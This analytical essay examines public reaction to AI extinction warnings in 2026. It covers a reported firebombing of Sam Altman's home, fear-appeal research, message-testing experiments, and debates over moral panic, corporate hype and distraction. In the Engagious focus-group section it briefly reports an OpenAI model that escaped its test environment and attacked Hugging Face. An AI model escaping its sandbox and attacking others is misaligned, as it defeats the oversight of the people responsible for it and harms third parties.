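At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), prosecutors allege that he carried out the attack, then hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either location.

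The state charges included two counts of attempted murder, with Altman and a security guard as the alleged victims. Federal prosecutors added charges over an unregistered firearm and damage by explosives. No court had yet tested these allegations.

According to the federal complaint, the man was carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". The document also threatened Altman, and its author wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill and commit crimes, he "must lead by example". ABC7 News' *TX man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) adds that the man allegedly had a list of names and addresses, apparently of board members.

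Altman responded within hours. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Campaigners condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous".

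Morris cites the attack as an example of how Doom narratives might lead members of the public to violence. The document gives that view some support, because it used the language of extinction and named AI company executives as opponents. If the allegations are true, belief in the danger was probably part of the motive.

It is much harder to show that hostile rhetoric was decisive. The studies of retweets, clicks and likes did not measure violence. A person can come to believe in "impending extinction" from a calm argument as well as from an angry one, so a more polite debate might not change that belief. Millions of people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone. The suspect's time on the forum suggests that his interest in the subject went back to about 2024, well before the alarm of September 2026. To judge how much rhetoric contributed, investigators would need to know what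 he read and what turned a belief about AI into a plan to kill a particular person.

Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline. People use the same label for researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% and want governments to regulate AI companies. Opponents can use the attack to discredit these researchers without answering their argument, and the researchers may then see any request for calmer language as an attempt to silence them.

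## What frightening messages do to the people who receive them

People frightened by a message may act on the danger or try to get rid of the fear by not thinking about it. Psychologists have studied what makes people respond each way since the 1950s, mostly using messages about smoking, disease and other health threats. Fewer studies have tested warnings about AI. These studies suggest that such warnings can change what people believe, but that warning about extinction is a poor way to get people to act.

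### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new, deadly and controllable they seemed. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that the ratings of 81 hazards varied mainly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard more when they see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to those who bear it. A hazard is more unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dimensions, bicycles low on both, handguns high only on dread, and microwave ovens high only on unfamiliarity.

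The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted government to regulate it strictly. Experts' judgments of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely. When Slovic's group had people rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students put nuclear power first and experts put it 20th.

Modern AI was not among these hazards, but its harms would probably differ in how dreaded and unfamiliar they are. Extinction risk has almost every feature of a hazard that is both dreaded and unfamiliar. A biased loan decision is unfamiliar, since the applicant may never learn that software was responsible, but it is less dreaded because nobody dies. A chatbot's mistake about a restaurant's opening hours is low in both dread and unfamiliarity.

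In tests of AI messages, extinction warnings have often done worst, although on this reasoning they should produce the strongest demand for action. One possible reason is that people who think AI could never kill everyone have no reason to dread that outcome, whereas Slovic's raters knew that handguns and reactors exist.

### Acting on the danger or managing the fear

A fear appeal tries to change belief or behaviour by describing a threat. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* gives its usual form: if you do not do what we recommend, something very bad will happen to you. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why such messages sometimes work and sometimes fail. It has three steps:

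1. The person judges the threat, asking how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message and go no further.
2. If the threat is frightening, the person judges efficacy. They ask whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy seems high, the person tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If it seems low, they try to control the fear instead.

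People can control fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains. The idea is older than Witte's model. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described similar reactions in 1953, including aggression towards the person giving the warning.

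Witte and her colleagues later turned the third step into a simple calculation:

*D = E − T*

where *E* is a person's score for efficacy and *T* is their score for threat, both from a questionnaire. A positive *D* predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control. Someone who scores 4 out of 5 for threat and 4.5 for efficacy should act. Someone who scores 4 for threat and 2 for efficacy should avoid the subject. The formula is crude, because it assumes that one point of efficacy exactly offsets one point of threat.

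### One warning written two ways

Here is an invented warning with low efficacy:

> AI companies are racing to build systems far more capable than people. Nobody knows how to control such systems, and they could kill everyone within ten years. No company will stop while its rivals carry on, and no government seems willing to make them.

This version describes the same threat with high efficacy:

> AI companies are racing to build systems far more capable than people. Nobody knows how to control such systems, and they could kill everyone within ten years. A bill in the Senate would make companies pass government safety tests and install an emergency off switch, but it is two votes short. Calling your senator takes two minutes, and the staff count every call.

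The bill is imaginary, but its two measures resemble proposals in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report on focus groups about AI messages.

The model predicts that readers who believe the threat will respond to the first version with fear control. They might scroll past, joke about the end of the world or decide that the writer is a crank. After the second version, they would be more likely to call or look up the bill. Readers who think extinction is impossible would ignore both versions because they never reach the second step, so adding a remedy would help only with people who already find the danger credible.

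The high-efficacy version is also harder to write honestly. If the bill had no chance of passing, or would do little to prevent extinction, the message would raise people's sense of efficacy by misleading them. The remedies in Jacob Coxon's posts were for companies and governments to carry out, and they gave ordinary readers little sense of what they themselves could contribute.

### The evidence from health campaigns

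Researchers have argued about fear appeals for decades. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoured them while the Drug Free Action Alliance thought they were ineffective.

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, is the largest meta-analysis of whether frightening messages persuade people. It combined 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a fairly small effect. The average person who received the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

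Fear appeals had a larger effect when they included a statement about efficacy (0.43) than when they did not (0.21), as Witte's model predicts. They also worked better for one-time actions, such as a screening test, than for repeated behaviour.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had a positive average effect even without efficacy statements, and found no circumstances in which they backfired. An article on the environmental site Resilience therefore goes too far in saying that fear appeals are only really effective when they increase efficacy. The findings also count against the model's prediction that a frightening message with no good remedy will make people reject the advice. However, these studies may underestimate avoidance, because participants in an experiment usually have to look at the message, while people outside one can avoid it altogether.

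The evidence that frightening messages change behaviour is weaker than the evidence that they change attitudes. A 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only studies that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. It found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

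### Why a collective risk is different

A health campaign can usually offer a remedy that protects the person who uses it, but people cannot individually protect themselves from extinction risk.

A vaccine that cuts someone's chance of dying from a disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 mostly benefits that person. If a million calls to politicians would together cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, and every call counts equally, one call reduces the risk by 1 in 100 million. In a world of 8 billion people, that is worth 80 lives on average, a very large benefit for a two-minute call. But the call barely changes the caller's own chance of survival, and the caller will never find out whether it helped. Response efficacy for a collective risk therefore depends on believing that many other people will act too.

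Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than smoking is. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published an experiment that compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Frightening, gloomy material increased sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. None of the 11 methods got people to do more of a tedious online task that paid for tree planting, and several led them to do less.

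*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested a more personal approach with American parents, who received letters written as if from a future child or another future person. The letters increased empathy but did not consistently change behaviour.

These results may help explain why Coxon's resignation post spread so far even though it offered readers little remedy. Sharing a warning takes a second and feels like doing something, but it is weak evidence that people will give up an evening to campaign.

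### Fear and anger

Fear and anger can have opposite effects on how people judge risk. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner measured how fearful or angry people generally were, and in one experiment induced the emotions by having people write about things that frightened or angered them. Fearful people made more pessimistic estimates of what would happen to them, and angry people made more optimistic ones. Lerner and Keltner attributed this to the sense of uncertainty and lack of control that comes with fear, and the greater sense of certainty and control that comes with anger.

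Soon after the September 11 attacks, Lerner and other colleagues induced fear or anger about terrorism in a national sample of 973 Americans. They found the same pattern, with fear raising people's estimates of future risks and anger lowering them.

Coxon's charge that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" could make readers angry or afraid. If the results carry over, readers who mainly felt angry may have judged extinction less likely than readers who mainly felt afraid, and been more willing to punish the companies. No experiment on AI messages described here tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving two groups the same facts, blaming the companies in only one version, and then asking both groups to estimate the probability of extinction and to sign a petition.

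It also matters whom people are angry with. Anger at AI companies may help a campaign against them, but Janis and Feshbach described aggression toward whoever gave the warning.

### Whether warnings change beliefs about AI

Short texts about the dangers of AI can change some opinions within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One excerpt warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views about humans losing control of AI did not clearly change.

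The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions about AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. For safety testing the ratio was 37, but participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, so some of the change may come from the difference in questions. If confidence in testing did fall, that is awkward for campaigners who want more testing, because it means lower response efficacy, which in Witte's model makes fear control more likely.

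Another 718 people in the study read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions used human terms, such as "think", and others avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions, which suggests that a text's content matters more than whether it makes AI sound human.

A live event had a modest average effect on an audience that was already worried. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Both before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies went largely unimpeded.

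The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the one centred on 50% to the next one up. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. There was no control group, and people who had just heard Soares speak may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

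Experts' views also changed little in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Their concern rose slightly after they read articles about AI safety, but the change was too small to be sure the articles had caused it.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a study of 1,200 Americans, compared articles about extinction risk that appealed to fear, hope or both. The article that appealed only to fear raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found this article less credible, which offset some of its effect.

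The hopeful article increased support for regulating AI the most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. This fits the role of efficacy in Witte's model, though the study measured support and not whether people acted on it. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

### Whether extinction moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case against leading with extinction. It argues that high-profile warnings have not produced a mass movement, and gives three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can become overwhelming, and they find it hard to relate to something that has never happened to anyone. The paper acknowledges that no direct experiments show these mechanisms at work in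 messages about AI.

A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

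This ranking is good evidence that other subjects appeal to more people, but it does not show that extinction messages fail, because a message can rank last and still work. If 10% of people would sign a petition without any message, 20% after one about jobs and 15% after one about extinction, the extinction message would rank below the jobs message but still raise signatures by half. People are also not very good at predicting what would make them act.

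A British experiment came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, describes a March 2026 trial in which the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. The group had said in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it would look at tangible actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

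On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are relative to one another and do not show how many extra signatures each harm produced.

In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is suggestive, but it does not prove that making people angrier would make them act. The researchers assigned people a harm to read about but did not control which emotion they felt, and people already inclined to campaign may get angry more easily.

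The post also contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest. But the rally at Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, which drew a little over 100 people, suggests that even enormous attention to extinction risk may lead few people to protest.

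Other tests found that warnings of catastrophe can persuade people. Neuroscience News reports that headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe in experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. In the first round of focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

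For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real incident had made future catastrophes plausible to people who had seen warnings about them as scaremongering.

The two rounds were not a controlled experiment, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between them. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the focus groups' reactions suggest that extinction messages perform poorly because people do not find the threat credible enough to be afraid. Trippenbach and colleagues emphasize a different explanation. They think many people push the thought of death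 away, which would be fear control, a later stage in Witte's model.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If people are avoiding fear, a campaigner should give them something effective to do, but if they do not believe the threat, the campaigner first needs evidence that it is real. The message tests from October 2025 and March 2026 came before the Hugging Face attack, so messages about extinction might do better if researchers repeated the tests now.

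To win support for some policies, campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. In the first round, participants supported all six measures Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general.

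## Is the alarm a moral panic, a sales pitch or a distraction?

Many critics of extinction warnings object to the alarm without arguing about how likely extinction is. They call it a familiar kind of overreaction, a way for AI companies to sell their products, or a distraction from the people AI is already harming. Any of these could be true even if the danger were real, since people can overreact to real dangers and companies can profit from correct warnings.

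### What makes a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a study of Britain's reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, explains that moral panics centre on "folk devils", outsiders whom respectable people blame for society's troubles. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe the usual sequence. The media exaggerate a fairly small incident, public figures condemn the people involved as a threat to society's values, and experts offer explanations and remedies. Authorities then respond with new laws, punishments or surveillance, which often outlast the panic.

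In 1994 two other sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, proposed five criteria for recognising a moral panic. The alarm of September 2026 meets some of them better than others.

| Criterion | What it requires | The alarm of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Many people are measurably worried | Met when pollsters raise the subject (73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival), but hardly anyone named technology to Gallup unprompted |
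| Hostility | People treat some group as an enemy | Partly met, mainly by anger at AI companies |
| Consensus | Much of society agrees that the threat is real | Partly met: senators from both parties agreed, but many researchers and commentators did not |
| Disproportion | The worry exceeds the danger | Disputed |
| Volatility | The alarm appears suddenly and fades quickly | Met by views of Jacob Coxon's post, less clearly by the warnings themselves, which have kept returning since 2014 |

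The alarm about AI fits the hostility criterion for a moral panic awkwardly. Cohen's folk devils were young people with little power to answer back, whereas AI companies are among the most valuable in the world and their heads can put their case to presidents. AI itself doesn't fit the role well either, since society can't shame or punish it. The "doomers" whom some critics portray as a cult are closer to Cohen's outsiders, but they are raising the alarm themselves.

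Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that the alarm doesn't fit the classical model of a moral panic and call it an inversion of one. In their account, the heads and chief scientists of AI companies spread the fear, and its target is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own software. This account leaves out much of the history. Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom had no AI company to promote in 2014, and Geoffrey Hinton left one in order to speak. Cohen's panics also involved outsiders who were blamed and outside moralists who condemned them. An inverted panic has neither, so it keeps little of Cohen's concept except the claim that people are overreacting.

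### Whether the alarm is out of proportion

Whether people are overreacting depends on how large the danger is. One simple way to compare dangers is by the average number of deaths to expect each year:

*D = p × N/T*

where *p* is the probability of extinction within *T* years and *N* is the number of people alive, about 8 billion. At 10% within a decade, the bottom of Evan Hubinger's range, *D* is 80 million deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. At 0.15%, it is 1.2 million, about the same as road accidents. At one in a million it is 800, and a post with 169 million views begins to look like a wild overreaction.

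People who accept Hubinger's figure and people who accept one in a million will therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same wave of alarm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that critics such as the editors of *Nature* overlook this. Calling the fear speculative does not answer it, because a speculative danger could still have a probability of 1%.

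A weakness of the principle is that, if any probability above zero were enough, a campaigner could justify almost unlimited alarm by making up a small number. There has to be some reason to believe the number, and experts disagree about what it should be. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy.

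Experts also disagree about which harms matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each choose the three of 24 AI risks that concerned them most for the period from 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% chose, only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random. Centralisation of power followed with 23.5%, and disinformation with 22.1%. The survey is a poor guide to concern about more distant dangers because it covered only those five years.

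Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that some signs of disproportion, such as campaigners inventing or exaggerating figures, don't require an exact estimate of the danger. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists repeated round numbers such as 10% and 20% and seldom asked for evidence. This criticism of the reporting is fair, but a rough personal estimate is not the same as a false statistic.

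Another sign is that attention changes much more than the danger does. Coxon's resignation drew about 150 times as many views as Mrinank Sharma's had in February, and the risk of extinction can hardly have grown 150-fold in seven months. At least one of the two reactions was therefore out of proportion, but the comparison doesn't show whether people overreacted in September or paid too little attention in February.

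In 1986, long before the current debate about AI, the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington objected to a well-known study that had described British alarm about mugging in the 1970s as a moral panic. Waddington argued that the study had no standard for a proportionate reaction, and that the term was more useful for polemic than for analysis. The objection is strongest for extinction risk, which has no past cases to count. It is weaker for some present harms. Luccioni and LaCroix mention fears that AI companions will replace human relationships, which research suggests are often exaggerated. Researchers can compare such fears with what happens to users, so evidence can support calling them a panic.

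### The cycle of technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben studied whether screens and social media make teenagers unhappy and found very small effects. Future's *Amy Orben wanted to answer a very modern question* repeats a comparison of their effect on well-being to that of eating potatoes. She then asked why similar scares recur. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), she notes that people once worried about novels and radios much as they now worry about smartphones.

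The cycle has four stages. A new technology spreads and people fear its effects on society, usually on children. Politicians want to be seen to respond, so they ask scientists for evidence. The scientists have no general theory from earlier technologies, so they start again with basic questions, such as how many hours people spend using the new one. Before they have good answers, another technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

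Parts of this cycle are easy to recognise in the debate about AI. The senators who arranged a briefing by AI researchers after Coxon's resignation turned to experts for guidance, as politicians do in the second stage. New models also appear so quickly that a careful study may describe one that few people still use. But scientists could measure how the technologies in Orben's examples affected users, even if slowly, whereas nobody could measure extinction afterwards and correct the mistake.

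Several critics put AI in this tradition. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks that US regulators no longer function and that the press's obsession with extinction hides this deadlier problem. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some of today's ethical concerns about AI may fade. It cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which people objected to new technologies, from portable cameras to drones, and later accepted them.

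Fears about AI may fade as fears about earlier technologies did, but a concern can fade because people get used to a loss. People stopped objecting to cameras, yet that doesn't prove that cameras left their privacy intact. A list of false alarms is also selective, because it leaves out the alarms that proved right. Even a complete record of past technologies would give only a starting estimate for AI, which people would have to adjust for how AI differs from them.

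Since writing about the cycle, Orben has argued with J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University that research on digital harms is too slow for governments to hold technology companies to account, as St John's College, Cambridge's *Harmful effects of digital tech* reports. In that view, society investigates its worries poorly and needs faster and better research. Orben does not use the cycle to argue that the companies are harmless.

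### How a warning could sell a product

The sales-pitch argument has three premises: warnings of extinction make AI seem powerful, this impression brings companies money, and companies give the warnings for that reason. Luccioni and LaCroix combine all three. They write that saying a technology can destroy civilization "implicitly certifies its immense power", and they call alarmism "sophisticated marketing hype". Jones uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology.

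The argument in Serazio (2026), *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, rests on only the first two premises. Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that people who have invested enormous sums in AI need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. A warning can therefore be sincere and still help to sell the product. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio's argument allows that he did not intend it as one.

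The first premise has some support, since headlines about extinction lead readers to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. That is different from making them want to buy it. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If danger attracted ordinary customers, companies would presumably use it in their advertisements.

Investors may react differently, but there is little evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They see no evidence that talk of extinction caused this and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the point doesn't depend on trusting the institute. Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech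 CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell during the alarm of September 2026. Many other things move share prices over a few days, so the fall proves little, but it doesn't support the claim that the warnings raised the companies' value.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes a historical case for the third premise. Kayser-Bril works at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. In December 1953, heads of US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new strategy for the same purpose, talking about much larger future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones.

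The evidence is mainly about timing. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement on extinction that AI company heads had signed, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. But ChatGPT appeared between 2021 and 2023, which could explain why officials began to think about more powerful systems. And the European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, after the warnings.

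Kayser-Bril finds it telling that no executive who signed the March 2023 call for a pause actually paused. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause together, so signatories who kept working while other laboratories did the same were not necessarily hypocritical. Elon Musk is harder to defend, since he announced his own AI company four months after signing the letter.

The comparison with tobacco can also support the opposite conclusion. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. If telling customers that a product might kill everyone were good business, older industries with dangerous products would probably have done it too.

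### Whether the people giving warnings mean them

Alexander calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". His best evidence is that Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology, so he cannot have been promoting his own company.

Alexander also quotes a *New Yorker* account of OpenAI in 2017, when an adviser Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money. In that meeting, at least, a senior executive did not treat the warning as a fundraising tool.

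Some people have also given warnings at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, campaign about catastrophic risk and have no major AI company to promote. Financial interests can bias people toward reassurance as well as alarm, and LeCun, who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried.

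This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. It is a weaker reply to Serazio, who doesn't claim that they are insincere. It also doesn't show why a company publicises some of its employees' fears and not others. A chief executive can believe a warning, notice that it impresses investors and repeat it more often. Amodei's views in 2013 are good evidence that he did not invent the fear for profit, but they don't show what has influenced each of his public statements since.

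### What companies ask governments to do

Lobbying is a better test of what companies want. Critics accuse them of regulatory capture, which here means using fear to shape the law, and the accusation has two versions. Ahmed (2026) makes the first in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, which says that AI firms invoke extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Luccioni and LaCroix similarly argue that licences and costly safety rules could protect large laboratories from new competitors. In the second version, companies hope to avoid any binding rules by persuading governments to trust them.

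There is some evidence of all three. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Licensing could have suited a large company. The next month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that they should not treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have placed its heaviest duties on the largest developers and exempted most small ones. Anthropic first asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Governor Gavin Newsom said when he vetoed the bill that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked the risks of smaller models.

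OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with a plan to use strict safety rules to keep out small rivals. It fits better with a company that talks about danger but resists particular laws that would bind it. The first month of the September 2026 alarm also ended with voluntary safety standards, which President Trump and the heads or senior executives of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed at the White House on 29 September (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*).

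This gives critics good reason to judge companies by the laws they support and oppose. But the industry isn't united. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured binding rules. A company's lobbying also has no bearing on how large the danger is, since tobacco companies lobbied in their own interest and cigarettes were still deadly.

### Two claims about distraction

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction may mean that executives use it to avoid questions about present harms, or that it takes up time and attention that those harms need. Either claim could be true without the other, since a cynical attempt to distract people could fail and a sincere warning could still draw coverage away from other subjects.

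Lennard argues that, whatever executives believe, existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" the harms AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The Hugging Face attack is another possible explanation for the timing. If executives did hope to make people forget about data centres, they failed. Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November elections.

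Swoboda and colleagues add that such a plan would be risky for a company, because frightening politicians about AI could easily lead them to pass more laws, including laws on present harms. Executives sometimes misjudge how the public will react, so the risk doesn't rule out the motive, but it makes distraction a less obvious strategy than critics suggest.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The claim about attention is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part more than once.

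| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

In each study, participants saw five headlines with short introductory texts about one subject: catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

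In Study 1, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. They did not lower ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in Study 1 and by less in Study 3, where the rise was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

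One result did point toward distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In Study 3, which was larger, the people who had read about extinction gave ratings 0.11 points higher than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points for that result, so reading about extinction is unlikely to lower the ratings by much more than 0.2 points.

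In Study 3, participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. These findings are good reasons to reject the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Nature*'s editors and other critics had presented distraction as a serious danger, but the most direct test found little sign of it in individual readers.

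But the design could miss some kinds of distraction. People could give both kinds of risk a high rating, whereas a reader with one free evening or $20 to donate has to choose between them. The questionnaire also named the immediate harms, so someone who had forgotten about biased loan software while reading about extinction would have been reminded of it before answering. Participants saw only five headlines, which is very different from months of news about one subject.

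### Newsrooms and legislatures

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Editors and politicians have to divide limited space and time in a way that survey participants do not. A newspaper may run one AI story instead of another even if every reader cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more carefully that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

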